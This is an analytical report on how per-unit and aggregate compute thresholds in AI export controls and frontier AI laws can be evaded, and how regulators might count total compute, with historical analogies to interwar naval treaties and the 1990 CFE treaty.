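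Owners could also make some computers faster by adding processors, so a customer could import a small configuration and expand it later. In a 1998 study, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer proposed that the government judge a computer by the largest configuration its buyer could assemble without the manufacturer's help. The proposal dealt well with upgrades but did not cover separate computers connected by a network.

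Computer clusters were becoming easier to build. In 1994, NASA researchers joined 16 ordinary personal computers into a cluster called Beowulf, using a standard network and free software, and many others copied the design. The official formula for computer speed added processors together, with a discount that could depend on how fast their links were. But exporters applied the formula to each computer they sold, not to whatever the buyer built from several of them.

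In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), GAO concluded that countries of concern could link uncontrolled computers into systems that were faster than the controls allowed, and that the limits couldn't prevent this. Many calculations ran poorly over the slow networks of the time, so a cluster was not always a good substitute for a single fast machine. The government meanwhile kept raising the limit, which by 2002 was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996.

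In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP), a measure it had agreed with other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control group:

APP = sum of (W × R) over all processors

R is a processor's speed in trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors. A computer with 1,000 non-vector processors, each performing 2 billion operations per second, had an APP of 0.6, below the first limit of 0.75. With vector processors of the same speed, its APP would have been 1.8.

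The weights focused the controls on specialised machines that were harder to imitate with ordinary parts. Buyers could still cluster permitted computers, and by adopting the new measure the government largely accepted that it could not control those clusters.

AI chips are easier to control than personal computers were, because only a few factories can make the best ones. A limit on each chip's speed is therefore more likely to work now than in the 1990s. But the more chips a buyer can get below the limit, the less each chip's speed matters, so regulators have also tried counting the total.

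### From a machine's volume to a country's total

The October 2022 rule required exporters to get a licence for certain items, including some that wouldn't otherwise need one, if they knew the items would go into a Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet or less (one petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s). A note in the rule equates that volume to 6,400 square feet of racks 6.5 feet high, and the volume may include the space between racks and adjacent floors.

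Because those spaces are included, a machine can still meet the definition if its racks are separated by aisles or stacked on several floors. But the test still depends on how densely the owner packs the hardware. If a machine with 180 petaflops at 64 bits is spread evenly over 83,200 cubic feet, any 41,600 cubic feet of it holds only 90 petaflops. The rule therefore rewards using more floor space, which costs little compared with the chips.

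Counting 64-bit and 32-bit operations suits scientific computing better than AI, which mostly uses shorter numbers. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the H800 performs about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so reaching the 64-bit threshold of 100 petaflops would take about 100,000 chips. It performs about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 3,000 chips would reach the 32-bit threshold of 200 petaflops. The 32-bit test therefore covers clusters that the 64-bit test would miss.

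The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further by setting limits for whole countries. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains that the rule required licenses worldwide for chips above the upper TPP limits. Close allies were largely exempt. Most other countries outside the arms-embargoed group could each import chips with a total TPP of up to 790 million from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, and had some ways to get more.

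Because the cap counted TPP instead of chips, a country could not get more computing by choosing faster or slower chips. Dividing an order between several buyers didn't help either if the order counted toward the cap. But each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using any of the country's cap.

An exemption like this rewards having more buyers. Thirty buyers that each used their full allowance could import about 51,000 H100s in one year, slightly more than their country's cap for three years. The allowance limited what each buyer could purchase, but chips bought separately could later end up in the same cluster. Universities and small companies had good reasons to want the exemption, and most of its users probably would not have intended to pool chips.

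A regulator can weaken this incentive by treating related buyers as one and by counting small orders toward the country's cap. Reuters reported in April 2025 that officials were considering lowering the exemption to about 500 H100s. Reaching 50,000 would then have taken about 100 buyers. A lower exemption makes coordination harder, but it also brings more ordinary buyers into the licensing system.

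The Diffusion Rule also encouraged the largest data-centre operators to spread their hardware. Companies with the broadest approval could place up to 25 percent of their AI computing capacity outside the United States and its closest allies, but no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. To use the full 25 percent, a company had to divide it among at least four countries.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, days before most of its requirements were due to start, so nobody knows how buyers would have reacted.

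### Computing that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese company doesn't need to import chips if it can rent them in another country. The Commerce Department addressed this with an interim rule on November 16, 2026, which also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips are going to data centres that provide a total of more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China and other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this threshold at about 750 H100s.

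At 40 percent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would perform a little under 10^25 FLOP in a year, almost enough for a single model to reach the EU's threshold. The restricted companies together could therefore rent that much computing from one data centre without the exporter needing a licence under this rule.

The threshold counts direct and indirect access to chips, totalled across "linked data centers", including digitally linked ones. Splitting chips between two linked data centres therefore doesn't lower the count. The total depends on what qualifies as a link, because an ordinary internet connection joins almost any two data centres. Data centres with no qualifying link count separately, so the rule gives a customer that wants more than 750 H100s a reason to rent from several unrelated operators.

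Exporters also have to find out who a data centre's customers are. If the operator won't or can't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows a licence is necessary. Without that presumption, exporters would have a reason not to ask. Data centres that run only commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt if they submit certain information. That exemption is harder to police than a chip count because the same chips can later be used for other work.

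The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* connects the change to fears that Chinese companies were renting NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on November 19. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days from that date to get a licence.

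As of December 2026, exporters have to check the chip's performance, its destination, the buyer's headquarters and the computing that the buyer's customers rent. For exports to China, the 2023 limits still determine which chips need a licence, and the January 2026 limits determine which applications get a case-by-case review. The rule on rented computing is still open for public comment. Its threshold would be harder to avoid if it counted all the computing one customer rents anywhere.

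## Counting everything a developer uses

If a rule adds up all the computing one company uses, the total stays the same however the company divides its hardware or its training runs. Such a rule can also include inference, which training thresholds leave out. The American state laws take account of a developer's size as well as its models, but they measure that size in money rather than computing.

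### Revenue and spending tests

Under SB 53, a developer has the heavier duties if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company therefore can't escape the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary that sells nothing. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois definitions "materially identical" to those of California and New York.

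New York's original law used a spending test. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it covered developers that spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. According to JD Supra, the total meant the cost of compute for training frontier models. No other state law came as close to adding up a developer's compute, but the $100 million threshold would have mattered mainly for developers of cheaper distilled models. One run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million in computing, so nearly every developer of a full-size frontier model would have exceeded the threshold anyway.

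Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which its draft federal bill builds on, uses both kinds of test. The table is based on the description in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Rule | Model condition | Size of developer | Affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, Illinois SB 315 and the final RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue from any source | Revenue added together |
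| RAISE Act as first signed | A frontier model costing more than $5 million | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | One entity's spending |
| Anthropic's framework | A very large model | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Baker Botts mention no rule |

Revenue has practical advantages. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology, in its annual review of the definitions, to aim for ones that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. The previous year's revenue fits both aims well, but it shows little about how much AI work a company does. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the law passed, cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Few of them will ever train a frontier model,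 and the law imposes nothing on them unless they do. The post objects more convincingly that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because a start-up with little revenue trained it. The $500 million threshold was a compromise that the bill's sponsors reached by raising it from $100 million to address opposition, according to the California Assembly analysis.

Revenue also depends on how a company records its sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that when a cloud partner sells access to its models, Anthropic records all the revenue, while OpenAI before 2026 recorded only 20 percent. If customers pay $1 billion for a model through a cloud partner, the developer has $1 billion in revenue under the first method and $200 million under the second. Both companies are far above $500 million, but for a smaller one the contract could determine which duties apply.

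The state laws add up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. The gap that arises when one firm trains a base model and another trains it further therefore also arises when two subsidiaries of the same group do this. If neither subsidiary has used 10^26 operations itself, on a literal reading the group has no frontier developer, and its revenue is irrelevant. A court might well read the law more broadly. Adding "together with its affiliates" to the compute test would make clear that affiliates' compute counts.

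### The case for regulating companies

Dean Ball, who had criticised compute thresholds in 2024, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed an alternative in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that the law should apply to large AI developers based on the characteristics of the company rather than those of a particular model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

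They argue, in part, that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. States may also define training compute differently. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a better design, then trains a small model with that design. If one state treats the small model as a descendant of the large one and another doesn't, the developer has duties for the small model in only one of them.

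Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe dangers that don't come from any single model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm badly, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Many small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. A drug, by contrast, stays much the same after the manufacturer ships it, so a regulator can approve it as a product.

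This is a strong case for duties that cover the whole company. For example, a developer could report new capabilities at regular intervals, and nobody would have to decide whether an update had created a "new" model. SB 53 already imposes some duties of this kind, since a large developer's published framework must cover its internal governance and its own use of its models.

The case for a spending trigger is weaker. Such a trigger replaces arguments about which operations count with arguments about which salaries, chips and data belong to general-purpose AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, and rough arithmetic supports them. If frontier training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every two years, the cost of the largest run grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year. After three years,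 the cost has risen 32-fold and the operations 91-fold. A fixed dollar threshold therefore still goes out of date, but more slowly than a fixed compute threshold.

The objection Ball and Ramakrishnan take most seriously is that a rule for the largest companies will miss dangerous capabilities if they spread to many smaller developers. They admit that they have no very good answer, but they still think the companies at the frontier would need their own rules. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest is presumably used for ordinary commercial work, but a regulator would learn nothing about it from a rule limited to the leading developers.

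### Where one company ends

If a threshold counts all the compute a developer uses, the developer gains nothing by dividing its machines, but has an incentive to divide itself into several companies. Some French groups may have done this to keep each company below 50 employees.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already look past corporate boundaries. Courts can "pierce the veil" and hold owners responsible for a company they have abused, and in bankruptcy they can pool the assets of related companies. Labour law can treat firms with shared management and operations as one employer, and banking rules depend on who controls whom. With so few companies at the frontier, they argue, a reorganisation in bad faith would be obvious. This is convincing for shell companies, but courts pierce the veil and pool assets after something has gone wrong. A regulator that wants notice before training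 starts needs a control test in the rule itself, and their sample text mentions only "an individual or entity".

A control test is least certain for joint ventures. Suppose two rich companies each own half of a venture that has no revenue and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The venture is a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law doesn't define control. If neither owner controls the venture, their revenue doesn't count and the venture avoids the heavier duties. Dividing the compute between the owners would not make either one a frontier developer, because each would have exactly 10^26 operations and the law covers only developers that exceed that number. A rule could attribute the whole run to both owners. Counting it twice does no harm if crossing the threshold only brings a duty, but it would be unfair under a quota.

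A contractor might train ten models for ten clients, using 2 × 10^25 operations for each. A rule that attributes compute to whoever runs the chips would count 2 × 10^26 operations for the contractor, while one that attributes it to whoever ordered the model would count 2 × 10^25 for each client. Attributing compute to the client fits most duties better, because the client usually decides what to train and whether to release it. For a single very large model, SB 53 might cover both parties, since it applies to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, but that description doesn't fit a contractor that trains them.

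A company could also spin off its laboratory. If the parent keeps control, the parent's revenue still counts. If the laboratory becomes independent, it may own thousands of chips but have had no revenue in the previous year, so the state laws would treat it as small. The same is true of any new laboratory with rich investors. A test based on research spending would cover both, which is a good reason to keep the second half of Anthropic's test and to count planned spending too. A rule could go further and combine companies when one depends on the other for money and chips, but a broad version would also combine independent developers with the cloud companies that invest in them.

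None of this works for a consortium of small contributors. If 1,000 participants each supply 2 × 10^23 operations, the model reaches 2 × 10^26, although each participant has used only a thousandth of that. When one organisation designs the model and starts the run, a rule can treat that organisation as the developer. A fully decentralised project has no such organisation, so only a count of the model's own training compute would show that the run was large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that New York's law exempts the Empire AI Consortium, a joint project, along with accredited universities doing academic research.

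Wealth alone matters much less under the current laws. A bank with $20 billion in revenue that trains a model using 10^24 operations has no duties in any of the three states. If it trains one using 1.1 × 10^26 operations, it has all the duties of a leading AI company, even if it never sells an AI product. Anthropic's framework would exempt the bank unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

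### Adding up use across cloud providers

To know a developer's total, a regulator also needs figures from every cloud company that rents it chips, since each sees only its own part of the work. Under the usual proposal, each cloud company would verify who its customer is, record the chips, time and network traffic that each large job uses, and send the record to a central body under an identifier that stays the same at every provider. The body could then add up a customer's use without seeing the customer's name. The identifier would also have to link affiliates, because a billing address and a credit card show who pays but not who owns the company.

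In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that such records would probably expose developers that divide their work to escape a threshold. They borrow the term "structuring" from the rules on cash. Their method first screens each job by its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest screening at 10^24, so that the records include parts of a run as well as complete runs. The method then adds up a customer's jobs that follow one another or exchange large amounts of data, and flags the customer for inspection if the total is too high. A developer can add misleading activity to a job, but it can't remove the computing that training requires. The method will produce false alarms, which Seferis and Fist accept in order to miss fewer runs.

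The argument rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training.
2. They can measure jobs without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They can identify their customers.
4. They share reports on large jobs with each other or with a central body.
5. Developers want to finish a model within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist think cloud companies already collect most of the necessary information, but that shared reporting is still missing. They consider the obstacle mainly political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate.

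The 18-month limit determines which customers a regulator can ignore. About 5,300 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would complete 10^26 operations in 18 months. A customer with fewer than 2,700 would need more than three years, and according to the paper, the frontier should have moved on by then. The cut-off has to fall as algorithms improve, because a later model could reach the same capability with less compute.

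"Probably feasible" is a fair description of the result, because the paper reasons through cases and doesn't test the method on real frontier training. It notes that public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent such training. The only case it identifies in which the method fails is a run whose parts hardly communicate. Low-communication training has advanced since the experiments it cites, but it still produces traffic that a cloud company could notice. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one full set of updates is about 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits per number. That traffic would be less suspicious if developers routinely trained across several sites, so adding up each customer's total compute would matter more than looking for unusual patterns.

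The method is much weaker where developers own their hardware. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no outside provider can report what they do. Google also rents chips to other developers, and would report on those customers. If large clusters had to be registered, regulators would know how much hardware such a company has, but they would need access to its records to learn how it uses that hardware.

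### Logging GPU-hours

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose using those records to verify that companies are slowing AI progress by moving compute from research to other work, such as serving customers. Each company would log all its computing in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). Every entry would give the type of chip and who used it. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and datasets, plus a pointer to any AI agent that started the job. For inference, the log would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into later training.

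The company would then sort the jobs into categories, estimate how many chips were idle, and publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the shares. In an example without a limit, research to improve the models' capabilities takes 64 percent of the compute and serving customers takes 19 percent. Another 2 percent serves customers but also supplies training material, and counting it as capabilities research brings that share to 66 percent. In an example with a limit, the capabilities share falls to 20 percent and customers get 51 percent. A related proposal from the Institute for Progress would shift compute away from automated AI research only after that research passed a risk threshold.

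Companies use many types of chip, so the log needs a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent. Measured by 16-bit speed, an hour on one chip in NVIDIA's GB200 system counts as about 2.5 hours on an H100. But the conversion could instead be based on memory bandwidth. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s for research and 100,000 H20s, which are slower but have faster memory, to serve customers. Research takes 87 percent of its compute if the chips are weighted by speed, but 46 percent if they are weighted by memory bandwidth. Few American developers would buy H20s, but the same problem arises with any mix of chips built for training and for inference. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion ratios. A single table of ratios for all companies would also stop each one from choosing the ratios that suit it.

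A GPU-hour also measures time, not work, so a company that makes its research code twice as efficient gets twice as much research from the same allowance.

The hardest boundary to draw is between capabilities research and everything else. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, but their category for other research allows "minimal" side effects on capabilities. A tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning could help people monitor the model and also make it better at mathematics, so a company and its auditor could reasonably disagree about how to classify it. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition, but they think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use the remaining research compute to make large capability gains. To help outsiders judge this, companies would publish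 descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, sampled at random in proportion to the compute they use.

Companies would have a lot of money at stake in these decisions. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, each percentage point is 10,000 chips, worth about $175 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reports 20 percent for capabilities research might really be using 26. They would first put the disclosures in the framework that SB 53 requires, since the law forbids materially false statements about compliance with that framework. But the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, and the boundary of capabilities research is so vague that many wrong classifications would qualify. Dean and Larsen want to move the disclosures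 as soon as possible to a channel with stricter liability, such as financial reports.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, tries to avoid the boundary. It suggests that at least 70 percent of a company's compute should serve outside customers and at least 25 percent should go to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities. The company would have to publish its safety work, with limited exceptions. If it used the safety compute for capabilities research, it would bear the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But safety researchers might avoid the company's most advanced code for fear of revealing it, which would make their work less relevant. Auditors would also have to settle disputes about what to redact.

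Limiting the share of its compute that a company can use for capabilities research also gives companies a reason to merge. Under a 20 percent limit, a laboratory with 100,000 H100s can use 20,000 of them for this research. If it merges with a company that uses 400,000 to serve customers, the combined company can use 100,000. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on total research compute instead. A fixed cap for each company would remove the gain from merging, but two companies would have two caps, so the regulator would again need a rule for deciding when to count them as one.

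## Limits on unit size in naval and conventional arms treaties

Governments had to choose between capping each unit and capping the total long before they considered regulating AI compute. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size of warships and exempted some small ones, and a 1990 treaty limited tanks and other weapons in Europe by type, place and owner. States adapted to all of these rules, but budgets and strategy also influenced their decisions, so a ship built exactly to a limit isn't always evidence of the incentive the limit created.

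### Large cruisers after Washington

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington naval treaty in February 1922 to stop an expensive race to build capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers. The treaty limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons (*Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*, 1922, in Foreign Relations of the United States). It also limited the total tonnage of replacement capital ships to 525,000 tons for the United States, enough for fifteen ships of the largest size, and 315,000 tons for Japan, enough for nine. Aircraft carriers had limits on each ship and on total tonnage too, so a navy that wanted larger carriers had to accept fewer of them.

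Cruisers were the smaller, faster warships that scouted for the fleet and protected merchant shipping. Under the treaty, a cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches in calibre, but a navy could build as many cruisers as it liked. According to *Treaty Cruiser*, the United States had proposed a limit on total tonnage that included cruisers, but the final treaty didn't contain one.

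The treaty did not limit total cruiser tonnage, so making each cruiser bigger did not reduce the number a navy could build under it. A 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns could usually beat a 7,000-ton ship with 6-inch guns, and its only disadvantage was its price. All five navies built cruisers of about the maximum size. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) describes these ships as a type no navy could "afford to be without", although European navies' experience in the World War had given them no reason to want it.

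Some navies wanted such ships before the treaty. A passage from Norman Friedman's *British Cruisers*, quoted in the online discussion *AHC/WI*, says that the US Navy's planning board asked for thirty cruisers with 8-inch guns in 1920, two years before the treaty. An American admiral thought nothing smaller could carry enough fuel to be much use in the Pacific. The government was unenthusiastic, and a reduced plan for five ships failed in 1921. Britain already had cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns, so the limit partly reflected ships that existed or that admirals wanted.

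The treaty probably had more influence on France and Italy. Their navies had less need to cross the Pacific, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute article, both had turned to fast light cruisers with 6-inch guns before the conference. Once every navy knew the largest cruiser its rivals could legally build, a smaller one looked like a poor investment.

Budgets limited how many cruisers each navy built. The US Navy drew up designs for its 1924 building programme, but its first treaty cruisers belonged to the programme for fiscal year 1926. According to the US Navy's history site, several governments were willing to negotiate because voters disliked military spending. The treaty therefore can't be credited with all the restraint that followed. Many historians call it a failure because the Second World War happened, but the Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar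 Diplomacy* (2025) cites John Jordan's *Warships After Washington* as evidence that the treaty achieved its limited aims.

### What the tonnage left out

The limits applied to a ship's "standard displacement", its weight when ready for sea with crew, ammunition and stores on board, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, the obvious alternative was to include some of the fuel and supplies, but the United States objected. American ships had to carry more fuel than most because of the distances in the Pacific. If fuel had counted, they would have had less weight left for guns and armour.

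Because the limit excluded fuel, designers could extend a ship's range while adding little to its counted tonnage, although the tanks and the hull around them still counted. They had to divide the rest of the 10,000 tons among guns, engines and armour. A US Navy sketch from November 1923, reproduced in Shipscribe's *Light Cruiser ... "Sketch A*, shows how much armour they were prepared to give up. It has twelve 8-inch guns and a speed of 34 knots, but its only armour is light plating on the conning tower, the protected post from which officers steered in battle. Even this design proved too heavy and too costly. Builders of the American treaty cruisers called them "tin clads".

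Designers could also misjudge how close a ship would come to the limit. The first American treaty cruisers, the Pensacola class, were roughly 900 tons under it because their designers had been so careful about weight, and later American classes used the spare tonnage for armour. Some Italian and Japanese cruisers were more than 1,000 tons over the limit, although their governments declared them compliant. The treaty provided no inspectors, and it required governments to report the displacement of new capital ships and carriers but not cruisers.

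A compute rule of the same form would cap the size of each cluster, for example at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not the number of clusters a developer has. Developers would have a reason to bring every cluster up to the cap and to improve whatever the cap doesn't measure. If it measured only processing speed, added memory wouldn't count toward the cap, just as fuel didn't count toward the limit on cruisers. NVIDIA's H20 shows that chip designers respond this way.

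A cap on cluster size would be less effective than the cap on cruisers, because a developer can train one model across two clusters, whereas a navy cannot combine two 10,000-ton cruisers into a 20,000-ton battleship.

### Totals and gun calibres in the London treaty

A conference in Geneva failed in 1927 because the United States and Britain could not agree on cruisers. In 1930, they and Japan accepted limits on total tonnage in London. France and Italy also signed the treaty, but these limits did not bind them. The figures come from NavWeaps' transcription of the treaty, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

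| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 tons, at most 18 ships | 146,800 tons, at most 15 ships | 108,400 tons, at most 12 ships |
| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

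The words "heavy" and "light" refer only to the size of the guns. A light cruiser could displace 10,000 tons, so a navy that had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers could build a ship of almost the same size with smaller guns. Japan did this with the Mogami class, which carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns and officially displaced 8,500 tons. The United States responded with the Brooklyn class, which had fifteen 6-inch guns and displaced about 10,000 tons. Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes but felt it had to follow with the Southampton class, which had twelve 6-inch guns and displaced about 9,100 tons.

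In 1939 and 1940, after the treaty had expired, Japan replaced the turrets on its four Mogami-class light cruisers with 8-inch gun turrets, making them heavy cruisers without altering their hulls. The ships' designers had apparently allowed for the change from the start.

The calibre rule explains why these ships had smaller guns, but it doesn't explain their size. The treaty limited each country's total light cruiser tonnage, so building larger ships meant building fewer. Japan's 100,450 tons was enough for eleven ships of 8,500 tons or twenty of 5,000. Japan chose fewer, stronger ships, which suggests that its strategy mattered more here than the treaty's counting rules.

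The negotiators had anticipated some trade-offs between categories. The United States could give up any of its last three heavy cruisers in exchange for 15,166 tons of light cruisers, or about one and a half tons for each ton given up. The treaty also let each navy use no more than 16 percent of its destroyer tonnage for ships above 1,500 tons. A compute treaty could similarly let each country use only a small share of its total allowance for clusters above a given size, which would reduce the gain from consolidation without banning large clusters.

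The split by calibre resembles a rule with separate allowances for training clusters and inference clusters. If the allowance for inference were larger, owners would have a reason to build inference clusters that they could later use for training. Converting them would probably take much less work than replacing a cruiser's turrets, because many chips can do both jobs.

### Torpedo boats of under 600 tons

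The London treaty exempted two groups of small surface warships from these limits. Ships of 600 tons or less were exempt whatever their weapons. Ships between 600 and 2,000 tons were exempt only if they had no torpedoes, no gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches, and a design speed of at most 20 knots.

Japan had a limited allowance for destroyers and used the exemption for ships of up to 600 tons to build small torpedo boats. The Chidori class carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes on about a third of the displacement of Japan's large destroyers. Twenty boats at the limit would have added 12,000 tons to the fleet, equal to 11 percent of the destroyer allowance.

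All this weaponry made the boats top-heavy. In March 1934 one of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm off Sasebo, killing about 100 of its crew. The navy gave the class lighter guns, removed half the torpedo tubes, added ballast and checked the stability of its other ships. Its next torpedo boats displaced more than 800 tons, so they did not qualify for the exemption.

The exemption was only one cause of the accident. Japanese designers also put too much weight high up on ships in the limited categories, because the navy expected to fight a larger American fleet and wanted each ship to be stronger than its opponent. But keeping a boat below 600 tons left them very little room for error.

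A small-cluster exemption such as the MIRI treaty's 16 H100-equivalents has the same form, and owners would have a reason to fit as much capability as possible into each exempt set. The risk of capsizing limits how much can be added to a small ship, but adding memory to a small cluster mostly makes it more useful. The London rule for ships between 600 and 2,000 tons is a better model because it set conditions on capability as well as size. The MIRI treaty's current text includes such a condition, a limit on memory. A rule could also cap the total exempt compute one owner holds.

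### The Ryujo and the carrier exemption

The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so a smaller ship that did the same job didn't count against a navy's carrier allowance. Japan laid down the Ryujo in 1929 with a planned displacement of about 8,000 tons, which meant it wouldn't have counted toward the 81,000 tons of carriers Japan was allowed.

The London treaty closed this exemption in April 1930, while the Ryujo was still under construction. Its new definition covered any ship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". At 8,000 tons, the Ryujo now took up about a tenth of Japan's carrier allowance.

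The navy also decided that the Ryujo's single hangar held too few aircraft and added a second above it, doubling the planned capacity to 48. This made the ship unstable, and it went back to the dockyard for changes after the Tomozuru accident. Japan had started the Ryujo as a small ship because small carriers were exempt from treaty limits, and it was left with an awkward design when that exemption ended.

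Closing the exemption worked because the new definition depended on the ship's purpose. It also applied to a ship already under construction, so Japan could not keep the exemption by having started early. An equivalent compute treaty would count every set of chips assembled for training, whatever its size. But inspectors would find it much harder to determine a server's purpose than to recognise a flight deck.

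Another London treaty, in 1936, tightened the definition of small warships. According to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, its category for lightly armed ships of up to 2,000 tons excluded any vessel designed to launch torpedoes or to exceed 20 knots. The tighter definition hardly mattered by then, because Japan had left the negotiations and, as Naval Gazing (2019) explains, the new treaty dropped limits on total tonnage. It returned to limiting individual ships, with a cap of 8,000 tons for cruisers and several escape clauses.

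### Tanks by type, place and owner

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, was meant to make a surprise attack harder. Its 22 members belonged to NATO or to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Each alliance could have up to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains.

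The treaty also divided this area into zones nested inside one another. The Federation of American Scientists' analysis, *Article III*, gives the limits for each zone. Of an alliance's 20,000 tanks, no more than 16,500 could be in active units, and no more than 10,300 of those could be in the zone covering central Europe and nearby countries. The rest had to be further away or in monitored storage. Aircraft and helicopters had no zone limits because they could move too quickly for anyone to enforce such limits.

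A country could lower its count by moving equipment out of the treaty area or assigning it to an owner the treaty didn't cover, and the Soviet Union tried both.

### The move beyond the Urals

Between January 1989 and the signing of the treaty, the Soviet Union moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 pieces of artillery east of the Urals, according to its own *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). The move was legal because no treaty was yet in force. But the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that such transfers had cut the number of weapons that countries were expected to destroy from 100,000 to 50,000. They also reduced the number of inspections the Soviet Union had to accept, which depended on how many units and depots it had in the area.

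The Soviet government gave other reasons for moving the equipment, saying that it was withdrawing troops from Eastern Europe, cutting its army and adopting a more defensive doctrine. Part of this explanation is credible, since equipment from the withdrawn divisions had to be relocated and 8,000 of the tanks went to units in the east. But the Soviet Union could have kept the equipment in the western part of the country, where it would have counted toward the treaty's limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* notes that no other country moved weapons out of the treaty area, and that some observers suspected circumvention.

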